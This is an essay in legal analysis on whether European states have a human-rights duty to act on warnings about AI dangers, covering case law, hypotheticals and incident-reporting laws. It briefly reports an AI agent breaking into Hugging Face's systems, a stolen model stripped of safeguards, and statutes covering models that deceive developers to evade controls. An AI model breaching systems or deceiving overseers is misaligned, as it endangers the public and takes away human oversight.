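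A state that can identify the source of a threat precisely therefore need not identify the victims precisely, provided it also has evidence that the source is about to cause harm. Without such evidence, the small number of AI companies supports the framework duty, because it makes AI development fairly easy to supervise. That duty does not require the state to identify victims.

### A date, a hostile group and three earlier attacks

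Opponents of a duty will say that the Beslan warning contained a date, a group that wanted to kill, and a pattern of three earlier attacks. Advocates can find a judgment in which the Court managed without each of these:

- The experts in Istanbul gave no date for the explosion.
- Nobody wished any harm to the people of Tyrnauz, the Russian town where officials ignored warnings of a mudslide.
- In the Maltese asbestos case the Court relied on research about a slow and invisible harm, and no earlier disaster at the shipyard had to prove that it was real.

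Courts have found foreknowledge of harms that had no known date or hostile actor, but in those cases other evidence made up for what was missing. The methane was measurable, mudslides came down the valley almost every year, and doctors had been publishing on asbestos since before the First World War. No judgment has found foreknowledge of a harm that had no date, no hostile actor, no precedent and no physical trace. Forecasts of an AI takeover come close to that description. They give a loose time frame, and there is a partial precedent in 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, but the company contained the breach and nobody died.

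If the Court always requires a precedent, a state will never have a duty to prevent a catastrophe that can happen only once. Judge Bårdsen expects the Court to interpret the Convention in the light of present-day conditions when AI cases arrive, and the Court could decide that some dangers are too serious to require a precedent. This gap is a reason for the Court to change its approach, but a government could fairly say that the new approach was not the law when the warning came.

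The objection is much weaker against narrower warnings. Students have attacked schools many times, and terrorists have used poison gas on an underground railway. When an AI company warns that a particular person is planning something similar, the state has precedents, evidence of hostile intent, and sometimes a date.

### A duty to regulate derived from precaution

Academic lawyers have written little on the subject. Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, noted that there was still no in-depth research on how AI affects the right to life. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) treats the state's duty as settled, saying that people have a right to government protection from catastrophic AI harms. It cites the guarantees of life and security in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and adds that about 80 per cent of countries have ratified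 at least four of the nine core human rights treaties. Wide ratification shows that states accept the right to life, but it does not settle how good a warning has to be before they must act.

The fullest argument is in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. They conclude that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, though they accept that scientists disagree about whether this threat exists.

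Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Treaties have since applied the principle to chemicals, biotechnology and public health. Druzin and colleagues argue that it now extends to any potentially irreversible danger and that AI is one.

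They then ask whether the principle obliges states to act or merely allows them to. To support an obligation, they cite an advisory opinion in which judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring seabed mining must be diligent even when the science is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A stronger version would make developers prove that their systems are safe before selling them. The professors find this logical, because developers know most about their own products, but they concede that it lacks sufficient international support. On the weaker reading, the principle only protects a government that chooses to restrict a product. For example, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has held that a government may base a health measure on a respected minority opinion.

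The fourth part of the article connects this to the right to life. Druzin and colleagues quote the *Osman* test and call it restrictive. They say that requiring a real and immediate risk would "reduce the utility of international human rights law" against grave but uncertain dangers, and they look for a broader approach elsewhere. They find it in these sources:

- The UN Human Rights Committee's general comment requires states to act on reasonably foreseeable threats, and it endorses precaution for environmental damage and climate change.
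- The same committee considered sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead in a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia.
- The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states must follow the precautionary principle to protect life from serious environmental damage.
- The Strasbourg court requires states to regulate dangerous activities, such as rubbish tips and reservoirs, and to set safety rules for hospitals.

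From these they derive a continuing duty to assess the risks of AI and to have laws and authorities that deter threats to life. The duty includes regulating private companies, and it applies whether the threat comes from a person or a machine, because the Court has already applied Article 2 to natural disasters. They leave the form of the regulation to others.

The article does not cite *Tagayeva*, which would have both helped and hurt its argument. The article describes the *Osman* test as one for threats to targeted individuals, but in *Tagayeva* the Court used the test to protect a large number of people whom nobody could have named. But the same judgment based Russia's liability on "sufficiently specific information", which warnings of human extinction lack.

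The professors' sources also support them less firmly than the list suggests. In the Torres Strait case, the committee did not find a violation of the right to life. Its endorsement of precaution concerns the environment, as does the Inter-American opinion. The article's footnotes record that a World Trade Organization panel found no authoritative decision recognising precaution as a general principle of international law, that one scholar would confine it to the environment, and that the International Court of Justice has refused to let it reverse the burden of proof. The professors acknowledge these disputes, but the phrase "general principle" in their conclusion makes it hard to see how much depends on them.

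### The critics of precaution

Critics object to the precautionary principle itself. In *Laws of Fear*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong version of it leads to paralysis, because regulating, doing nothing and everything in between all carry some risk. John McGinnis sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks". He thinks the benefits of AI are certain and the danger remote, and that governments should therefore wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argue that precaution would slow the adoption of AI and hold back economic growth and social progress.

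Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein does not support the other critics on this point, because he accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate and proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for them. Their reading is fair, but Sunstein was advising regulators on good policy, and his advice does not show that people have a human right to such protection.

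McGinnis's advice to wait is less persuasive now than when he gave it in 2022. He argued for postponing regulation until governments knew more, and they now know a good deal more, though still not how likely a catastrophe is. Since 2022 they have set up testing institutes, received two international scientific reports and seen an AI agent break into another company's systems.

The critics' best argument is that precaution can also lead to deaths. UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to protect the right to life, for instance by limiting outbreaks of disease. If a rule delays a system that would have found a new antibiotic, the patients who die in the meantime also had a right to life. This makes it hard to derive a ban or a long pause from Article 2, because a court would have to compare deaths on both sides without reliable figures for either. The argument is much weaker against testing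 models before release, which delays useful systems only a little.

The professors could reach most of their conclusion without the precautionary principle. The Court already requires states to regulate dangerous activities, so they would only need to show that developing frontier AI is one. The Council of Europe handbook says that states' duties "may require" them to assess the risks of AI systems and reduce those they identify. The handbook is guidance for officials and does not bind the Court, but a government would find it awkward to contradict it in Strasbourg.

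### Four invented cases

The four cases below are set in an imaginary European state that is party to the Convention and has an ordinary police force and a small AI testing institute.

In an open letter to the government, three hundred scientists and the heads of four AI companies warn that AI could cause human extinction within ten years. They name no system and describe no plan.

The preventive duty almost certainly does not arise, because nothing in the letter points to an immediate risk and there is nobody the police could protect or arrest. The letter matters more under the framework duty, for which awareness of a general problem is enough. It gives the government reason to ask its own experts whether the claim is sound, and makes it harder to defend having no rules. It is doubtful that the Court would find a violation on this basis, because states have a lot of freedom in deciding how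 and when to legislate.

It would also be hard to find anyone entitled to complain, since the letter's warning concerns everybody equally. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a Hawaii resident who relied on AI leaders' own statements about existential risk. He asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show that it had the safety measures it had itself called for. Because he sued the company, his claim did not depend on what any government knew.

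In a hypothetical case about biological weapons, the government's institute tests a model that a local company will release in a month. Untrained volunteers attempt harmless tasks that stand in for making a pathogen. Ten percent of those with only internet access succeed, compared with 40 percent of those who also use the model. The institute tells the health ministry, which does nothing, and the company releases the model.

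If a hundred people in the world seriously wanted to make such a weapon this year, and the model raised each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one would succeed would rise from about 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. So the finding can be very important even though it does not identify an attacker. But the institute measured only how well volunteers did at substitute tasks. It does not know how many people want such a weapon, or whether the same help would be enough in a real laboratory.

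The preventive duty probably does not arise, because no particular attack is expected. The framework duty very probably arises, and it is more demanding here than in the case of the letter, since the state has its own evidence about a particular product. The ministry would also have to find out more before the release, for example by having specialists repeat the test. A duty to inquire is the safest conclusion, because inquiry places little burden on the state and the Court has required it for other serious risks.

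It is less certain whether the ministry would have had to delay the release. In the Finnish gun case, the Court held that concrete doubts about a gun owner obliged the police to use a modest power they already had. If the law allows the ministry to postpone a release, a judge might apply the same reasoning to a dangerous model. But the Finnish police had doubts about one man with one gun, and the Court has never treated software as a dangerous object of that kind.

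In one hypothetical case, an AI company tells the interior ministry in March that six named people have stolen a model and removed its safeguards. Two of them have served prison sentences for a bombing. The company has copies of messages in which the group discusses using the model to produce a poison gas and releasing it in the capital's underground railway "before the summer".

The preventive duty arises, and this is the most certain of the four verdicts. The warning is vaguer than the Beslan intelligence about the date but more precise about the attackers, like the messages that reached Sri Lankan officials before the Easter bombings. The police can look for six people without guarding every station for three months. The passengers are a target population that the state can protect, and poison gas on a railway is not a speculative danger.

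The government might say that the company could have forged or misread the messages. That would justify checking them before acting, but the check would have to be quick. The AI model hardly affects the legal analysis, which would be much the same if the group had stolen a chemistry textbook and a drum of solvent.

If the company reported only that six people had stolen a model, and not what they planned to do with it, the state would know of no threat to anyone's life, since the thieves might just want to sell it. The state would have to find out who they were and what they wanted, and the preventive duty would arise only if it found such a threat. If the thieves were known terrorists, a court might well expect protective steps before the police had found a plan.

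On a Tuesday, a company reports to the police that a 19-year-old user has asked for the floor plan of his former school, written about the people he hates there, and said that everyone will remember Friday. The report includes his name and address.

The police almost certainly must make inquiries at once. They can visit the user, ask his family about weapons and check whether he has a gun licence. The preventive duty very probably arises too, because the report identifies a person, a school and a day. The student in the Finnish case had posted only cryptic texts and videos, with no threat against anyone. If this user had merely asked an AI system about past massacres, the police would be in much the same position as the Finnish police, and might have to do no more than take away his gun if he had one.

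The user may be writing a novel, and the police have to respect his privacy and freedom of expression. They could not hold him for weeks on the strength of the report, but they would be justified in talking to him and warning the headteacher. Many people are sceptical about treating chatbot conversations as a legal matter. After families sued OpenAI over a Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT, Michigan Public (2026) quoted a critic, Goldman, who asked whether such a lawsuit was "the right way to regulate speech". But his concern was with the company's liability, and it is less persuasive once the police hold a report about a named school.

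If the company bans the user on Tuesday and tells nobody, the state does not know of the danger, and it probably has no duty to protect the pupils on Friday. The families would have to argue that the lack of a reporting rule breached the framework duty. Their argument would be stronger if the government knew that companies were finding such threats and not reporting them, but no judgment has required states to make AI companies report their users.

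## What a warned state would have to do

In the Beslan judgment, the European Court of Human Rights criticised Russia for what it had failed to do, but did not give a general list of duties. Each criticism implies something that any state would have to do after a warning serious enough to trigger the preventive duty.

| What Russia lacked | What this implies for any warned state |
|---|---|
| A command centre | One body with enough authority takes charge of the threat |
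| An evaluation of the threat | That body works out how serious the danger is and whom it threatens |
| Enough officers for road checks | Resources match the assessment |
| Reports back from the local police | The body checks that people on the ground have understood its orders and can carry them out |
| A warning to the school and the parents | The people exposed learn of the danger |
| Effective action against the fighters, or proper guards at the schools | The state disrupts the threat or shields the likely targets |

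Police orders before the attack had required many of these things, including clear communication channels and contingency plans. North Ossetia also had an operational management group for counter-terrorism, but the Court had no information that this group took part in the preventive measures. A state therefore has to give the warning to a suitable body as well as set one up.

A government can put someone in charge, assess a threat, find resources and check on progress without knowing the target or the date. It can warn or shield people only if it has some idea who they are. AI warnings are usually vague about victims, so the organisational requirements apply to them more easily than the protective ones. Where a warning is relevant only to the framework duty, the state still needs a competent authority and some expertise, but it has much more freedom to choose when and how to act.

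### Discretion and its limit

In paragraph 492 of the judgment, the Court left the Russian authorities free to guard the schools or to go after the fighters. It would presumably not have found a violation just because the other option looked better afterwards.

A state has discretion over which measures to take, but they must be reasonably capable of reducing the risk, and Russia's orders to understaffed police stations were not. A government that relies on this discretion would probably also have to show that somebody made a choice.

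A government warned about AI would face a similar choice. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in the software that 200 hospitals use, and its developer will release it in five days. The health ministry can shield the hospitals by repairing the software, or it can intervene and ask the developer to wait. If technicians can repair ten hospitals a day, only 50 will be safe by the release. Repairs alone would be a poor choice if the ministry could have obtained a fifteen-day delay, but they would be enough if the release were a month away.

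The Council of Europe advises in its handbook on AI that states generally have a wide choice in how they regulate business, but that this choice could be much narrower when AI systems pose serious risks to human rights.

### Acting on a warning about AI

A company that finds something alarming might contact the police, a cybersecurity agency, a health ministry or an AI regulator, and each might see only part of the problem. One office therefore has to receive such warnings and be able to bring in the others. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to give a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the names of a main contact and two substitutes, so officials will know whom to call.

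The office then needs people who can test the claim. In the European Union, this is a job for the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model to evaluate it (European Commission, 2026). Sixty independent experts, who recently met for the first time, advise the AI Office and the national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

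It is less clear that the AI Office has enough staff. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced models said in 2025 that its AI safety unit should grow to 100 people and that nobody had the job of following frontier AI development. Their statement accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of those rules. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, but the problem they described resembles the one with the road checks in North Ossetia.

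Someone must also be able to order a change. The AI Office can require a company to reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if discussion fails. That is sensible for routine supervision, but after a warning that specifies a date, officials would have to be ready to skip the discussions.

Finally, the state would have to decide what to tell the public. The Council of Europe's handbook cites *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2014), a case about divers, for the principle that the right to information includes risks that have not yet materialised. After an AI warning, practical instructions that people can act on, such as advice to hospitals to update a certain program, would often be more useful than a general alarm.

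### What companies already have to report

Three American states and the EU have passed laws that oblige AI developers to report dangerous incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the US AI market.

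The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Most of these companies have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets the deadlines.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with yearly audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
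| Computing operations used in training | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ (presumption) |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
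| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In the American states, a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European deadlines depend on the harm. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have fifteen days to report serious harm to someone's health, even if they only reasonably suspect that the model caused it, according to the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident.

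The American laws leave a large gap in preventing deaths. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. But the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report are mostly harms that have already happened, such as the theft of a model that results in death or injury. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

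Under these definitions, a developer whose model had been stolen would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The 24-hour rule does not close this gap, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. A company that read a user's plan to attack a school would not have to report it. On the published facts, the Hugging Face breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident either, unless the agent had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. The EU code is somewhat better, because a stolen model could count as a serious cybersecurity breach.

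Officials also learn about dangers in advance by other means. Large developers in California must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. New York and Illinois have adopted the same rule. In Europe, companies that follow the code give the AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market. They must also send the office their safety framework, which has to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk category than any they have built. The regulator therefore gets a rough date from the people best placed to estimate it.

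The Act will also require providers of AI systems in sensitive uses, which it calls high-risk, to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Commission says the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

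The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and it binds only those that ratify it. Its principles of transparency and oversight call for openness about how organisations develop and use AI systems, but it sets no deadline for companies to report incidents. A state that ratifies it therefore accepts something close to the framework duty, but the treaty does not give it a channel for urgent warnings.

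### Whether reports make it harder to deny knowledge

Compulsory reports leave a record, so after a disaster a government could hardly say that nobody had told it. In the Istanbul rubbish tip case, the Court could say when the councils received the experts' warning. An American incident report must include the date, a plain description of the event and the reasons it qualifies, and officials must review it.

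Reporting laws could also affect what a state ought to have known. If a large developer sends no risk summary for two quarters and no official asks why, a court could hold the state responsible for failing to learn of the risks those summaries would have described. The Court reasoned similarly about the Turkish building permit.

But a report proves knowledge only for the government that receives it. California's officials may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. In Europe, the main recipient is the AI Office, and the EU is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. If a report also reaches a national authority, that member state knows of the danger. If the report goes only to the AI Office, a government could say that it never saw it. Victims would answer that the member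 states created the AI Office to receive such reports for all of them, and no judgment settles which side is right.

A record can also help protect a government from being judged in hindsight. If officials received a vague report, tested the claim and found nothing, their file is good evidence of what they knew at the time.

### False alarms

False alarms could take up a lot of police time. Suppose companies send the police 1,000 reports a week about worrying users, and five of the reports in a year concern a real plot, which is one in 10,400. If each check takes an officer a day, the police need 200 officers for this work alone.

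Companies could sort the reports and pass on only the most worrying 2 per cent. If these covered four of the five plots, four officers could check them, and one report in 260 would concern a real plot. But the police would never hear of the fifth plot, and its victims' families would ask why.

The Court has not ruled on how many false alarms a state must tolerate. Its refusal to impose impossible burdens suggests that the answer depends on how burdensome each precaution is. An unnecessary telephone call to a headteacher does no harm, whereas recalling an AI system that hospitals use could endanger patients. A sensible government would therefore start with easily reversible steps, such as temporarily taking the student's gun, which the Finnish police could have done. It would reserve drastic steps for confirmed warnings, unless waiting would mean losing the last chance to act.

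### Secrecy

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a public warning can expose an informer or show attackers where a system is weak. All three American laws keep incident reports out of public records. California will publish only anonymous, combined information each year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also keeps unredacted audit reports from the public.

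Secrecy between officials worries me more than secrecy towards the public.

The law requires California's Office of Emergency Services to limit access to the reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. In Illinois, the attorney general and the emergency agency receive a redacted version of the auditors' findings, according to Morrison Foerster. These rules protect trade secrets, but the officials who would have to act may see less than an auditor the company hired.

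Authorities can often tell people what to do without telling them why. A school can close for a day without parents learning who informed the police, and a software company can release a fix before anyone publishes the flaw.

### Companies that fear liability

A company may report less if its reports help people to sue it. The EU code tries to prevent this by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and act legal notes that the Commission has taken the same position. This statement does not stop a claimant from using the facts in a report. New York's law gives victims no right to sue over a breach of it, though they can still sue on other grounds.

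The American fines are also small. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.002 per cent of revenue, while a fine of 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion. A company that expects a report to bring expensive lawsuits might prefer to risk the Californian fine. Smaller frontier developers in California and New York also have to report, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

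California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could gain time by investigating slowly. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72-hour deadline can also start when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

Employees can disclose information that their company withholds. California forbids AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. California's first yearly summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, so it is too early to tell whether fear of liability is stopping companies from reporting.

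### Developers outside Europe

Most frontier AI developers are in the United States or China, which the Convention does not bind, so a complaint in Strasbourg could concern only what a European government failed to do.

Lack of control over a territory does not remove the duty altogether. In *Ilaşcu and Others v. Moldova and Russia* (2004), the Court held that Moldova still had to use the diplomatic, economic and legal means available to it to protect people in Transdniestria, a breakaway region it did not control. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Transdniestria is legally part of Moldova, while a laboratory in California is outside the territory of any European state.

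A European state could still do several things after a serious warning:

- It could ask the developer and the developer's home government what they know, and request a delay or stronger safeguards.
- It could use its power over its own market. EU members can turn to the AI Office, which can fine a foreign company and restrict its model. The 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU would need powers of their own.
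- It could investigate people on its territory who use a model to plan an attack.
- It could strengthen its defences by repairing software, stocking medicines and preparing hospitals, whoever built the model.

The fine gives the EU some influence because its size depends on a company's worldwide turnover, not its European sales, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. But withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop a group elsewhere from using it to make a pathogen, and an epidemic would spread across borders. A regulator also cannot recall a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have kept a copy. A European state would have to rely mainly on its own defences against those dangers.

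The *Osman* test covers only steps within a state's powers, so a government that asked the developer for a delay, was refused and prepared its hospitals would probably have done its duty even if an attack succeeded. Doing nothing because the developer was American would be much harder to defend, since the Court expected the authorities in Tyrnauz to post observers even though they could not stop the mudslides.
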